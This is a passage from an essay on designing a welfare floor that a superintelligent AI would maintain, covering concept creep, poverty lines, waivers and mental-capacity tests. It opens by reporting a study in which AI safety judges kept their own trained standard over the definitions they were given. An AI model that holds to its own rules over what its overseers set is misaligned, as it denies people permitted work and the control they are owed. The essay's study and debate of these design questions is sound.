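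Other evidence points to rigidity. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models that judge whether requests to an AI are safe. They gave the models definitions of safety that differed from what the models had learned in training, for instance by allowing some usually forbidden content, but the models mostly kept to their own standard. An AI with this trait would be less likely to raise its floor gradually, but it might also keep enforcing the old floor after people had voted to lower it. However, developers replace models often, and if each new model learned from people's latest judgements, any widening in those judgements would pass into the AI even if no single model ever drifted.

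None of these experiments is a direct test. A direct test would give a modern language model a long series of cases in which serious suffering becomes steadily rarer, and check whether its verdict on the same borderline case changes. Levari's 273 research proposals would be a convenient starting point. In one version of the test, the model should judge each case in a fresh session with no record of the earlier ones, so that it can't adjust to how rare suffering has become.

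### Safeguards against creep

In the human experiments, students widened their concepts even when researchers warned them about creep, which suggests that a warning is not enough to prevent it. A floor needs something outside the judge's memory to keep it fixed.

When people set the floor, they could agree on verdicts for a fixed set of several hundred detailed cases, including severe ones that the AI will later eliminate. The AI, and any people who oversee it, would judge the same cases again every year without knowing which they were. If Ines, with her aching back and unhappy marriage, is judged above the floor in the first year and below it in the fortieth, the standard has moved. People would then know about the move, though not whether it was a mistake. Severe cases may also steady the judges. Albrecht and Spektor report a later experiment by Levari in which the widening shrank or disappeared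 when the rare category came to include more extreme examples.

Reference cases would also make feedback possible, because people can tell the AI whether it matched the agreed verdict on an old case, even though nobody can tell it whether it was right about a new one. Lyu and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals could mix scans with known answers into a radiologist's work. The danger is that judges who get feedback while suffering is rare may overcorrect and start to miss even clear cases, which for a floor would mean leaving someone in agony. Mixing in many severe cases should reduce this danger, because the judge would then see suffering more often than it occurs.

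These checks can only detect changes in how the AI applies the floor. People can also rewrite the rule itself, as AI companies have done in widening the rules for when a chatbot steps in. Requiring, for example, a two-thirds majority in two votes ten years apart would make that harder. The requirement should cover the definitions and reference cases as well as the number, because otherwise people could change the floor by redefining "suffering". Each proposal could also count as a change from the original floor, so that voters see how far small steps have added up. A proposal to go from 7.9 to 8 would then appear on the ballot as a rise from 5 to 8.

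A high bar for changing the floor also protects a floor that was wrong from the start, and it delays progress as much as it delays creep. Designers can limit this problem by applying the bar only to the AI's power to overrule people. An ordinary majority could then add to what the AI offers, since people can turn down an offer. Neglected children would need a separate rule because they can't accept offers.

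Expiry dates work better for increases than for the whole floor. If the floor lapsed every twenty years, people who depended on it would live in fear of the next vote. But an increase could lapse after twenty years unless voters renewed it, while the original floor stayed in force. This would put the burden of argument on those who want the higher floor. An expiry date would do little against the change in attitudes that Volokh describes, because after twenty years many voters would be unable to imagine life without the increase. Some communities could keep the lower floor in the meantime, so that others could compare the two.

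## What the history of poverty lines shows about fixed and relative floors

Poverty lines are the best record of how governments have set minimums and argued about raising them. A poverty line is weaker than a floor because it only identifies who counts as poor and doesn't oblige anyone to help them. A statistics office can raise a poverty line with almost no effort, whereas an AI that maintained a floor would have to act on every increase.

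### How statisticians build the two kinds of line

An *absolute* line is the cost of a fixed standard of living. Statisticians usually price a basket of the food people in the country eat, add an allowance for clothing, shelter and other needs, and then raise the total only as prices rise. The official line in the United States is absolute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2021*, officials derived it from a tight food budget and the share of income that families spent on food, and have since adjusted it only for inflation.

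A *relative* line is a share of the median, the income that half the population exceeds. The European Union's measure uses 60 per cent. Poverty can be abolished under a relative line, though people sometimes assume otherwise. If the median is $50 a day, the EU line is $30, and raising everyone below it to exactly $30 leaves the median at $50 and nobody below the line.

The American poverty line shows that a floor need not rise in real terms, since its purchasing power has hardly changed since the 1960s. As a result, it has fallen further and further behind what a typical family has. The government also publishes a supplemental measure that tracks recent family spending on food, clothing, shelter and utilities. In 2019 the official line for two adults and two children was $25,926 and the supplemental one was $28,881. The Century Foundation considers both too low.

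### Sen and Townsend

In *Poverty in the United Kingdom* (1979), the sociologist Peter Townsend counted people as poor if they lacked the resources for the diet, activities and living conditions customary in their society. On this view, a poverty line has to change as customs change.

Amartya Sen argued in "Poor, Relatively Speaking" (1983) that a purely relative poverty line gives absurd results. If a famine halves everyone's income, the line halves too and measured poverty does not rise. It would also be absurd to call someone poor because he can buy only one Cadillac a day when his neighbours can buy two. Sen held that poverty is absolute in what people are able to do but relative in the goods this takes. One of his examples, taken from Adam Smith, is the ability to appear in public without shame. Smith noted that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but that an English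 day-labourer of his own time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt.

Townsend replied that society shapes even the need for food, because how much people must eat depends on the work they do. He also feared that governments would use an absolute core of needs to justify meagre benefits.

In practice, Townsend and Sen would both raise the poverty line, measured in money, as a country grew richer. They disagree about whether some wants should never count, however common they become. An AI that followed Townsend would raise the floor whenever customs became more expensive, while one that followed Sen would first check whether people could still do the things that matter without the new goods.

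### The World Bank's revision of 2025

The World Bank's international poverty line is the closest thing to a global floor. In 1990 researchers found that the national lines of six very poor countries came to about $1 a day per person, adjusted for differences in the cost of living. The Bank has since revised the figure several times as new price data arrived, and it reached $2.15 in 2022. The original line was in 1985 prices and the 2022 line in 2017 prices. US consumer prices rose about 2.28-fold between those years, so the line had, if anything, fallen slightly in real terms.

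In June 2025 the World Bank raised its international poverty line to $3.00 a day. According to its *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), staff took the median of 23 low-income countries' national lines, which was Burkina Faso's at $3.04, and rounded it. The estimated number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million.

Rising prices account for only part of the increase to $3. According to Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025), adjusting for US inflation alone would have raised the line to $2.38, and using all the new price data would have raised it to $2.46. The other 54 cents, nearly two-thirds of the increase, came mostly from countries raising their own poverty lines.

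The Bank also had new data on incomes, which showed that the world's poorest people were better off than it had thought. With these data and a line raised only for inflation, the estimate for 2024 would have fallen from 692 million people to about 540 million. The new, higher line added about 277 million people to that figure, bringing the estimate to 817 million.

Several of the countries, mostly in West Africa, raised their lines after adopting more detailed household surveys, which recorded spending that earlier surveys had missed, especially on things other than food. *Global Poverty Revisited Using 2021 PPPs and New Data on Consumption* (Foster, Jolliffe and colleagues, 2025), the working paper behind the revision, explains that countries often raised their lines to suit the new measurements. Mali's line went from $1.95 to $3.41 and Togo's from $2.17 to $3.51, though roughly a sixth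 of each increase is US inflation.

### Creep, correction or both

World Bank staff write that the new line mostly reflects better measurement of basic needs and does "not reflect rising ambitions of what it means to be non-poor." This explanation is convincing for the national lines. A line meant to cover what poor people need should rise when a survey starts counting bus fares and soap.

It is less convincing for the world as a whole. Most of the improved surveys were in West Africa, but the higher line applies everywhere, so a country whose surveys had not changed would have more people counted as poor without anyone there becoming poorer. Business Recorder's *Pakistan's threshold* reported that the share of people in extreme poverty in Pakistan rose from 4.9 to 16.5 per cent. Moatsos's *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* (2025) gives three official estimates of India's poverty rate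 for the same year, 2011. They are 22.8, 16.2 and 27.1 per cent, depending on which round of price data the Bank used.

The revision was therefore a correction at the national level but something close to creep at the global level. The global line's purchasing power rose by about a quarter because an unchanged rule was applied to new inputs, even though nobody had decided that the world's poorest people were entitled to a quarter more. An AI could raise its floor in the same way, without any drift in its judgement, if better sensors detected needs that it had previously missed.

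The case that poverty lines have crept upward is stronger for the Bank's higher lines. It raised the line for upper-middle-income countries from $6.85 to $8.30 a day, and acknowledges that its new lines for middle-income countries partly reflect rising standards. It had also begun to monitor poverty at that higher line, alongside the international line, as part of its own goals. Pritchett and Viarengo would go much further, with an upper line of $21.50 a day, because they worry that governments will treat poverty as solved where extreme poverty is already rare. Their proposal resembles the widening of categories that Levari found when bad cases became rare, except that they make it openly and give reasons.

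In 2016 a commission led by the economist Tony Atkinson recommended that the World Bank leave its poverty line unchanged until 2030, but the Bank has revised it twice since. The commission also suggested a supplementary measure based on the cost of basic needs, calculated the same way in every country. The Bank declined, saying that telling countries how to measure poverty would be "paternalistic and disrespectful". By deferring to national governments, it gave up control over how high its own line would go. The designers of an AI's floor would give up the same control if they let each community define its own minimum and then took an average.

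Fixing a sum of money would not have solved the problem either, because the same sum can buy very different standards of living in different countries. Moatsos cites European researchers who priced a comparable standard of living in each EU country. Replacing the resulting national poverty lines with a single line of $21.82 a day would cut the number counted as poor in Finland by 82 per cent and raise it in Romania by 56 per cent.

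When the World Bank moved its poverty line to $2.15 a day, its staff calculated which new line would leave the global count of poor people unchanged in a chosen year, to address the worry that they were changing the standard for judging progress. The same check would be useful to an AI's designers. Publishing that line alongside the adopted one at every revision helps readers distinguish real changes in poverty from changes in how it is measured.

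### A line that is partly relative

Richer countries generally set higher lines. In 2021 prices, Uganda's is $1.52 a day and Norway's $43.16. Jolliffe and Prydz (2021), in *Societal Poverty*, used 699 national lines to design a global line that follows this pattern, and the Bank has published a *societal poverty line* based on their work since 2018. In 2021 prices, the formula is

societal line = the larger of $3.00 and ($1.30 + half the country's median).

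The World Bank's societal poverty line equals the international line in countries where median income is below $3.40 a day, and above that it rises by 50 cents for each extra dollar of median income. The earlier version, in 2017 prices, was $2.15 a day or $1.15 plus half the median, whichever was higher. Because the line rises with incomes, it is harder for people to rise above. The World Bank's *Societal poverty measures in the Poverty and Inequality Platform (PIP)* reports that between 1990 and 2019 extreme poverty fell by about 30 percentage points, to 9 per cent of the world's population, while societal poverty fell by about 20 points, to 28 per cent.

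### What happens when incomes rise tenfold

Suppose the median in a rich country is $50 a day and AI multiplies it by ten. The lines then compare as follows, with a much poorer country for contrast:

| Line | Median of $5 | Median of $50 | Median of $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed international line | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Societal line | $3.80 | $26.30 | $251.30 |
| 60 per cent of the median | $3.00 | $30.00 | $300.00 |

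The choice of line hardly matters in the poor country but matters a great deal at a median of $500. The societal line is a compromise between fixed and relative lines only while people are poor. Its fixed $1.30 makes up a third of the line at a median of $5 but about half of one per cent at a median of $500, so in a rich world the societal line is effectively a relative one.

A superintelligence would need to do very little to bring everyone up to the fixed line. Even if the 817 million people below it had nothing, giving each of them $3 a day would take about $900 billion a year in international dollars. But someone living on $3 a day among people living on $500 a day might be unable to see a doctor, attend school or speak to his neighbours if everyone else did these things with equipment he couldn't afford.

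Under a relative line, the AI's task would not end as people became richer. If every income rose tenfold, someone who was poor on $20 a day would still be poor on $200, and the proportion of poor people would not change. If everyone else's income rose tenfold and a man like Denis stayed on $40 a day, he would go from above the line to far below it with no change in his life. An AI could also keep Denis above a line set at 60 per cent of the median by holding other people back, so that the median stayed below about $67 a day. If the floor had lexical priority and the AI could not raise Denis's income, it would prefer this to a tenfold rise in everyone else's.

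Sen's approach avoids both results. People would fix a list of things that everyone must be able to do, such as eat well, get medical treatment, learn, and take part in their community, and the AI would keep working out what goods this takes. If medical appointments moved to a device that everyone wore, the floor would include the device, but it would never include a yacht just because most people had one. The cost of the floor might well fall, since AI would make many of these goods cheaper. The approach is weakest on the shame Smith described, because an AI could protect Denis from it by changing what his neighbours find shameful, which would be cheaper than giving him a shirt but much more intrusive.

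The help the AI offers could safely rise and fall with median income, but its power to overrule people should not. If the AI could override anyone below a relative line, it would gain authority over more people whenever their neighbours got richer.

### Goods that AI cannot multiply

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called goods *positional* when their value to one person depends on how many others have them. He compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. A floor of $300 a day can't guarantee such goods. If AI made everyone ten times richer, flats beside a particular harbour might cost ten times as much too, and much of the money would go to whoever owned them.

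Rank is the hardest case for a floor, because half of any population is always in the lower half. A floor can still protect people from humiliation or from being at another person's mercy, which is roughly what Anderson's standard of equal citizenship requires. It also helps if people compare themselves on many scales, so that a bad chess player can be the best baker on his street.

Good locations are scarce, but people can share them. An AI could guarantee everyone access to the harbour, through a public beach or two weeks a year in a flat assigned by lottery, without guaranteeing anyone a permanent home there. Someone would still have to decide which places to share and which to leave to the market, and superintelligence doesn't make that decision easier.

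Human attention is limited to twenty-four hours per person per day. If a floor promised everyone an hour of another person's company each day, people would have to give an hour each on average. That is possible, particularly if AI took over much of their work. But nobody may want to sit with Denis, and carers who already have $300 a day would need high pay to do it. The AI could pay them or keep him company itself, though he might not think an AI's company counts. Forcing people to sit with him would violate their freedom.

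### Guaranteed incomes and shares of AI wealth

Most proposals for sharing the gains from AI involve money. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman proposed a fund that would tax large American companies and privately held land at 2.5 per cent of their value each year and pay every adult citizen in dollars and shares. He estimated that it could pay each adult about $13,500 a year within a decade. He also wanted to prevent people from selling or borrowing against their future payments. This would protect the payments in the same way that Tomas's room is protected by a rule that he can't give it away, and it would stop Denis from pledging his future income to a bookmaker. In 2024 Altman suggested a variant in which everyone would own a share of an AI system's computing power, to use, sell or donate.

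The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would have AI companies promise to donate part of their profits if these became extraordinarily large. Such a share behaves like a relative floor. Payments grow with the economy without anyone voting to raise them, and they shrink if it shrinks, so a share alone doesn't guarantee a minimum.

Cash trials give some evidence of how people use such money. In an American trial that Altman helped to fund, Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 people who received $50 a month. The larger payments led people to work between one and two hours a week less on average, and leisure increased more than any other activity. Recipients also spent more on food, rent and transport, and gave more to other people. For someone who wants freedom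 above a floor, the leisure that people chose is part of the point, though the drop in work may disappoint someone who cares about output.

The largest trial is in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly has paid more than 20,000 people in 195 villages. Some villages received about 75 cents a day per adult for two years, some were promised the same for twelve years, and others got a single payment of about $500. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2023 that recipients did not work less overall or spend more on alcohol, and that many moved from wage labour to their own businesses. People with the twelve-year promise started more businesses than those with two years of payments, although both groups had received the same amount by then. Expecting the floor to last seems to have made people more willing to use their freedom to take risks.

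These trials are closer than the laboratory experiments to the floor an AI would provide, because people lived on the money for years, but they differ from it in scale. The American recipients were scattered among neighbours who got nothing, so they could outbid them for a better flat. They couldn't have done so if everyone had received the same payment. Both trials let recipients spend the money as they chose, and the averages they report can hide a few who spent it much as Denis would have.

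## Whether people may waive the floor

The cash trials let people spend the money however they liked, even badly. A harder question for a floor that covers more than money is whether a competent adult may refuse its protection in order to climb dangerous mountains, go on hunger strike, live as an ascetic or die.

A hermit who sleeps on stone and eats once a day needs a waiver only if the floor requires him to use the food and housing it provides. If the floor guarantees only access, he can decline them without a waiver, but he could still ask the AI to withdraw the offer permanently so that it can't tempt him. That is a much bigger decision than turning down help today, because he would lose the right to ask for it later.

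### Mill's exception and Feinberg's defence of risk

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that others may hold a man back from a damaged bridge if there is no time to warn him. But where harm is only possible, Mill thought that nobody but the man himself can judge whether his reason for taking the risk is good enough. Others may warn him but must then let him go, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. On this rule, the AI should warn a mountaineer of the danger and then let her climb.

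Mill thought people should normally leave a man's choices alone out of respect for his liberty, but he made an exception for a man who sells himself into slavery, because that choice ends his liberty. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom can't require that anyone be "free not to be free".

This argument could justify a great deal of interference if its point is to preserve as much future freedom as possible. Death ends all of a person's freedom and a lifelong vow ends some of it, so the AI could forbid people to choose either. The argument justifies less if its point is to protect a person's standing to make decisions at all. A slave still has a will, but his owner's decisions replace his own, whereas a dead person is in nobody's power. On this view, people can't waive the few protections that secure their standing to choose. These would include not being anyone's property and being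 able to ask for help again. Food and shelter would be included only so far as people can't make their own decisions without them, which is close to Shue's argument for subsistence rights.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg went further than Mill in defending voluntary risk-taking. His *Harm to Self* (1986) treats personal autonomy as a kind of sovereignty, like a nation's over its territory. According to Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg holds that preventing sufficiently voluntary self-harm is never a good reason for a criminal ban, while preventing self-harm that isn't voluntary enough always is. Feinberg asks for stronger evidence of voluntariness when the possible harm is greater or harder to reverse, so the mountaineer faces an easier test than someone who wants to die.

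A nation can give up its independence by treaty, which suggests that a person could give up his own. Feinberg's main reason for refusing to enforce slavery contracts is that courts can hardly ever be sure that someone entered one voluntarily. A superintelligence might be sure, and Feinberg would then lose much of his reason to void the contract. Mill's reason would remain, because it doesn't depend on doubt about whether the person agreed voluntarily.

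Another reason to limit waivers applies even when people judge well. If people can sign the floor away, others can press them to. A landlord could demand a waiver from every tenant and evict anyone who refused. Not recognizing waivers given in exchange for something would protect people who want to keep the floor, without affecting the hermit, who gets nothing for his.

### Where courts and legislatures have drawn the line

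English law lets any adult with decision-making capacity, roughly the ability to understand and weigh the decision, refuse medical treatment even if refusing means death. In 2002 the High Court found that a paralysed woman, known as Ms B, had capacity, so her refusal was enough to make it unlawful for the hospital to have kept her on a ventilator.

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets stricter requirements for refusing life-sustaining treatment in advance than for refusing it at the time. An advance refusal must be in writing, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if the person's life is at risk. The Act's code of practice adds that an advance refusal can't rule out basic care, such as warmth, shelter, hygiene and the offer of food and water by mouth. These rules closely resemble a welfare floor in which nobody can sign away access, but people have an almost unlimited right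 to refuse what is offered.

English courts have treated hunger strikes in the same way, and in 1995 a judge held that prison staff could respect a competent prisoner's decision to starve. American courts have often let prisons force-feed hunger strikers. A floor can take away a means of protest as well as the choice to suffer, because a hunger strike would put no pressure on anyone if everyone knew that the AI would step in before the striker died.

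Assisted dying needs someone else to act, and the law requires much more. Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025) sets out the requirements. The person must be an adult with capacity who has a serious and incurable condition and is in an advanced state of irreversible decline. Her suffering must be intolerable to her, with no relief available that she considers acceptable. Two practitioners must assess her, and she can withdraw at any point. If her death is not reasonably foreseeable, at least 90 days must pass between the start of the first assessment and the procedure, and the practitioners must be satisfied that she has seriously considered other ways to relieve her suffering.

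In 2024, 16,499 people in Canada had an assisted death, about 5.1 per cent of all deaths. Another 692 withdrew their requests, 68 of them immediately before the procedure. Only about one in 240 people who reached that point withdrew, so the final confirmation seldom changes the outcome, but without it those 68 people might have died after changing their minds. Among requests that ended in either an assisted death or a withdrawal, people withdrew about 14 per cent when death was not foreseeable and 2.5 per cent when it was. The compulsory wait may explain part of this difference, and people who aren't already dying also have more to reconsider.

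None of this lets a healthy adult waive the floor. Canada permits assisted death only for people whose suffering medicine can't acceptably relieve. They can't be protected from both suffering and death, so they choose between the two protections.

Waivers, like floors, can widen over time. In 2021 Canada extended assisted dying to people who were not close to death. Vachon, a critic of the system, argues in *Canada's MAiD Regime Faces a Reckoning* (2026) that governments have weakened the safeguards. Vachon contrasts today's numbers with the 1,018 deaths in 2016, though the federal law took effect only in June of that year. Annual growth in assisted deaths has slowed, from 36.8 per cent in 2020 to 6.9 per cent in 2024. On 7 October 2026 the government dropped its plan to include people whose only condition is mental illness, according to CityNews' *Key dates in the evolution of Canada's medically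 assisted dying laws* (2026). It also announced a law to let people with an incurable illness consent before the illness takes away their capacity. Angelus News' *Canada drops plan to allow euthanasia for mental illness* reports that Quebec has allowed this since 2024.

Courts have been less willing to accept consent to injury by other people. In *R v Brown* (1993), the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, upheld by three votes to two the convictions of men who had injured consenting partners in sadomasochistic sessions. An adult could consent to blows that caused no real injury. Consent to real injury counted only in activities that the law accepted, and Lord Templeman gave the examples of surgery, ritual circumcision, tattooing, ear-piercing and violent sports such as boxing. No procedure would have made the defendants' conduct lawful. Templeman observed that "No one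 can feel the pain of another" and doubted that the partners' code words for stopping were reliable.

Some of his reasons would satisfy a soft paternalist, since several of the partners were young and the men had used drink and drugs to obtain consent. He also thought that such encounters "breed and glorify cruelty", which is a claim about harm to society. But none of the partners suffered permanent injury, while boxers may consent to blows meant to knock them unconscious. The law on consent seems to depend more on which activities judges respected than on how badly anyone was hurt. An AI that copied it would accept waivers for dangerous activities that people admire and reject them for disreputable ones.

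Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, earned his living by letting nightclub customers throw him a short distance onto an air bed while he wore protective gear. In 1991 a mayor banned one of his shows. A local court annulled the ban, but in 1995 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, restored it. The Council held that the show offended human dignity, and that protecting dignity was part of keeping public order. Wackenheim's agreement made no difference, and there was no procedure for waiving this protection. He replied that there was no work for people like him in France, and that dignity consists in having a job.

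In *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002), the UN Human Rights Committee found no violation of Wackenheim's rights, but it decided only that the ban on dwarf tossing didn't discriminate against people with dwarfism. It declined to consider his claim about private life because he hadn't first raised it in the French courts. *"Dwarf Tossing", Human Dignity and Individual Agency* treats the case as an example of the tension between rights based on dignity and rights based on agency, and stresses that the performer, not the club owner, brought the challenge.

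France's better argument was that such shows might lead strangers to treat other people with dwarfism worse. If so, the state had a reason to intervene, but that reason had nothing to do with protecting Wackenheim. If the aim was to protect his own dignity, officials overruled him about something he was better placed to judge. Dignity is therefore a poor candidate for a floor that nobody can waive, because onlookers can always see a life they dislike as undignified.

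### Four designs and two hard cases

The legal rules suggest a scale of designs for an AI's floor, from strictest to loosest:

- *No waiver.* The AI enforces the floor whatever the person says.
- *Delay and repeated confirmation.* A waiver takes effect after, say, ninety days, and lapses unless the person keeps confirming it.
- *Withdrawable waiver.* A waiver takes effect at once, and the person can cancel it at any time.
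- *Free waiver.* A waiver takes effect at once and can bind the person permanently.

An invented case tests whether people may waive the floor. Anselm has a nerve disease that causes extreme pain. The AI could cure it, but he believes God wants him to bear the pain for the rest of his life, and he asks the AI never to relieve it, even if he begs.

The other is Denis. Suppose he has a good week in June and starts treatment for his foot. He knows that he gets low every winter and gives things up, so he asks the AI to ignore any waiver he makes before March. This is *advance self-binding*, sometimes called a Ulysses contract, after Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Gamblers in Britain can already do something similar through GAMSTOP, which blocks them from online betting for a period they choose and doesn't let them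 cancel early.

| Design | Anselm asks for lifelong pain | Denis asks the AI to ignore his winter waivers |
|---|---|---|
| No waiver | The AI cures him against his will | The AI treats him all winter, and would go on doing so in the spring whatever he wanted |
| Delay and repeated confirmation | The AI relieves his pain for ninety days, then lets it return for as long as he confirms his choice | A waiver he makes in December takes effect in March |
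| Withdrawable waiver | The AI leaves him in pain until he asks for relief | He can stop treatment in December and may lose the foot before he changes his mind |
| Free waiver | The AI leaves him in pain even if he begs | The AI has to choose between his decision in June and a permanent waiver in December |

The delay does nearly everything Denis asked for without holding him to a promise. It suits other people badly, such as Ruth, who is dying, refuses morphine and may not have 90 days. Canada allows for this by dropping the 90-day minimum when both assessors think the person is about to lose capacity, and practitioners did so for 50 people in 2024.

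A withdrawable waiver suits Anselm better, provided he can really withdraw it. A fast is still a fast if the person could stop, so he keeps most of what he wants. He may object that begging for the pain to stop would be a moment of weakness and not a change of mind. A superintelligence could answer this by suspending the pain for an hour each month and asking him, while his head was clear, whether he still wanted it. If he did, the pain would return. He might resent even that hour, but the alternative is to trust a decision he made before he knew what twenty years of pain would be like.

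Denis's request shows why the AI can't always obey the most recent instruction. If it did, nobody could bind themselves to anything. Canadian law partly solves this problem. Someone close to death, whom practitioners have approved for an assisted death on a set date, can waive the requirement to give final consent in case they lose capacity first. The Criminal Code cancels that waiver if they then resist by words, sounds or gestures. An earlier decision can replace the consent of someone who no longer has a view, but it can't justify killing someone who resists.

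The reason seems to be that death is irreversible, which suggests a rule for the AI. It should follow a later protest over an earlier decision when carrying out that decision would do lasting harm. It may hold to the earlier decision for a limited time when doing so only postpones what the person now wants. Under this rule, Anselm's pain would end when he begged, and Denis would have to wait until March, when he could still refuse treatment. Someone could fairly ask why Denis's decision in June should override what he wants in December, if he is competent both times. The rule doesn't settle whether he was wiser in June or in December, and it relies on the fact that he loses only a winter by waiting.

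### When more choices can be undone

A superintelligence might make far more choices reversible. If it could regrow a lost foot, refusing treatment would leave Denis on crutches for some months, so on Feinberg's sliding standard the AI would need little evidence that his refusal was voluntary. It could ask him again afterwards. Mill's exception would also apply to fewer cases, because an arrangement that a man can leave whenever he asks isn't slavery.

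Better cures would probably remove many requests to die. In 2024, Canadian practitioners recorded why 689 people withdrew their requests, and 315 of them had accepted some other way to relieve their suffering. Health Canada notes that people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, an incurable disease that causes progressive paralysis, made up 2.7 per cent of assisted deaths. Motor neuron disease, the wider group that includes it, accounted for only about 0.4 per cent of all deaths.

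Some losses would still be irreversible. The AI could cure Anselm after thirty years but couldn't give him those years back. The closest modern equivalent of selling oneself may be asking the AI to remove one's ability ever to want anything different. If a woman did this, the AI might be able to restore that ability, but she would never ask it to. One safeguard would be to agree beforehand on a date when the AI brings back her old outlook for long enough to ask her once whether she wants to keep the change.

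Reversibility could also lead the AI to interfere more. It might reason that forcing treatment on Denis does little harm, since it could give him back his ulcer if he insisted, but it couldn't undo having overruled him. Some people also want their choice to be final. A woman who asks to die because she considers her life complete doesn't want the AI to revive her in a better century, and an AI that revived everyone would enforce a floor that nobody could waive.

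### Why a waivable floor differs from no floor

A floor that people can refuse still does more than give them what they would have chosen anyway, because many people below it haven't chosen anything. An infant or a man unconscious in a ditch can't waive the floor, and nobody can waive it for them, so the AI protects them. Without a floor, they depend on whether somebody happens to help.

Under a withdrawable waiver, the person also keeps her claim to the floor. If she gives up her home at thirty and wants one at fifty, she doesn't have to persuade anyone that she deserves it. Under a free waiver, someone who permanently signed the floor away at nineteen would be as exposed at fifty as if it had never existed. This is the main reason to let people waive the floor but not their power to return to it.

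A floor also makes it easier to believe that people who refuse protection do so freely. Wackenheim said that he had no other work, so his critics could suspect that he performed only because he was poor. If he had kept performing with a secure income that did not depend on it, they would have had little reason for that suspicion.

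## Using decision-making capacity instead of a welfare level

A waiver counts only if the person was able to make it, so a designer might base the AI's whole rule on that ability. The AI would consider how someone reached his decision and ignore how badly off he was. It would override him only when he was unable to make that particular decision. This is soft paternalism with a test of decision-making capacity, which English law already has.

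### The test in English law

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* covers England and Wales. Under its third section, people can't make a decision for themselves if they are unable to do any one of these things:

- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain that information
- use or weigh it in making the decision
- communicate the decision by any means.

A person passes the first part if he can understand an explanation in simple language, and he only has to remember it long enough to decide. Blinking an eye for yes or no counts as communicating.

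The Act presumes that everyone has capacity, so anyone who claims a person lacks it must show that this is probably true. Before concluding that someone can't decide, others must take all practicable steps to help them decide. Neither an unwise decision nor a diagnosis proves incapacity, although the inability to decide must result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. The test applies to one decision at a time. *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide by the mental health charity Mind, explains that someone may be able to make simple decisions but not a complicated one, such as whether to move into a care home.

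Denis clearly has the capacity to decide about his foot, since he understands the ulcer and refuses treatment for a reason of his own. He might still lack the capacity to decide whether to bet if a compulsion stops him from using what he knows about the odds and his rent.

People with decision-making capacity don't have to use it. Culver and Gert, in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, hold that a competent patient who decides by flipping a coin is still competent. But assessors who aren't allowed to consider the decision itself will miss some failures of reasoning. Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, accepts that a bad choice isn't enough to show incompetence but thinks assessors should consider the person's reasons for it.

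### How often people fail, and how far assessors agree

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso tested a similar set of abilities in the MacArthur Treatment Competence Study, published in 1995. They compared hospital patients who had schizophrenia, depression or heart disease with healthy people from the community. About a quarter of the patients with schizophrenia did badly on each measure of understanding, appreciation or reasoning, and about half did badly on at least one. About a quarter of the patients with depression and one in eight of those with heart disease did badly on at least one. A diagnosis is therefore a bad substitute for a test, but the number of people who fail a test depends heavily on how many abilities it requires.

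Later studies differ widely on how many psychiatric patients lack decision-making capacity. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients with severe mental disorders* describes a review of 37 studies in which a median of 29 per cent of patients lacked capacity for treatment decisions. In *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients*, which used hospital records, patients lacked capacity in 63.6 per cent of the 1,732 admissions with a recorded assessment. Staff probably assessed the patients whose capacity they already doubted, since they recorded an assessment for only 14 per cent of admissions for schizophrenia. Fewer than 15 per cent of the assessments reported the proper criteria.

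Incapacity is also common in general hospitals. In 2004, Vanessa Raymont and colleagues estimated that at least 40 per cent of patients on acute medical wards lacked capacity, and that their clinical teams seldom noticed. Such estimates can depend heavily on the test's pass mark. *Medical Decision-Making Incapacity among Newly Diagnosed Older Patients with Hematological Malignancy* reports a structured test that graded 114 people with blood cancers from 0 to 4 and counted anyone below 4 as incompetent to some extent. Twenty-eight people, or 24.6 per cent, scored below 4. Fourteen of them scored 3, so lowering the pass mark by one grade would have halved the number.

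Assessors can agree closely about capacity when they use a structured interview. In a 2005 study by Ruth Cairns and colleagues, two interviewers used one to assess 55 psychiatric inpatients separately, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.82. Kappa is 1 when assessors always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. In a 1997 study by Daniel Marson and colleagues, five doctors judged the same people with mild Alzheimer's disease and agreed 56 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.14. Some of the difference must come from the structured interview, and some from the patients, since people with mild dementia are often close to the threshold for capacity.

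An AI that applied one standard of decision-making capacity to everybody could be perfectly consistent and still be inaccurate. Assessors can check their verdicts only against other people's verdicts, and a slightly misplaced standard would affect everyone at once. If the AI wrongly judged that one adult in a hundred lacked capacity, it would gain power over more than fifty million people who could decide for themselves.

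### Raising the standard with the stakes

In *Deciding for Others*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock proposed that as the expected harm of a decision rises, the person should need more capacity to make it, and the assessor should be more certain that they have it. This *sliding scale* matches some common practice. *Assisted dying requests from people in detention* notes that legal systems tend to set stricter preconditions for interventions with more serious and lasting consequences.

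Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, object that danger doesn't make a decision harder. A juggler who can manage three balls but not four fails at four because it is harder, whatever the risk. They imagine a woman with a mild cognitive impairment who has appendicitis. She understands that surgery will probably save her life, but she can't compare the small benefits and risks of an extra X-ray. Under the sliding scale, she could be judged able to decide about the X-ray but not the surgery, even though the surgery is the decision she understands.

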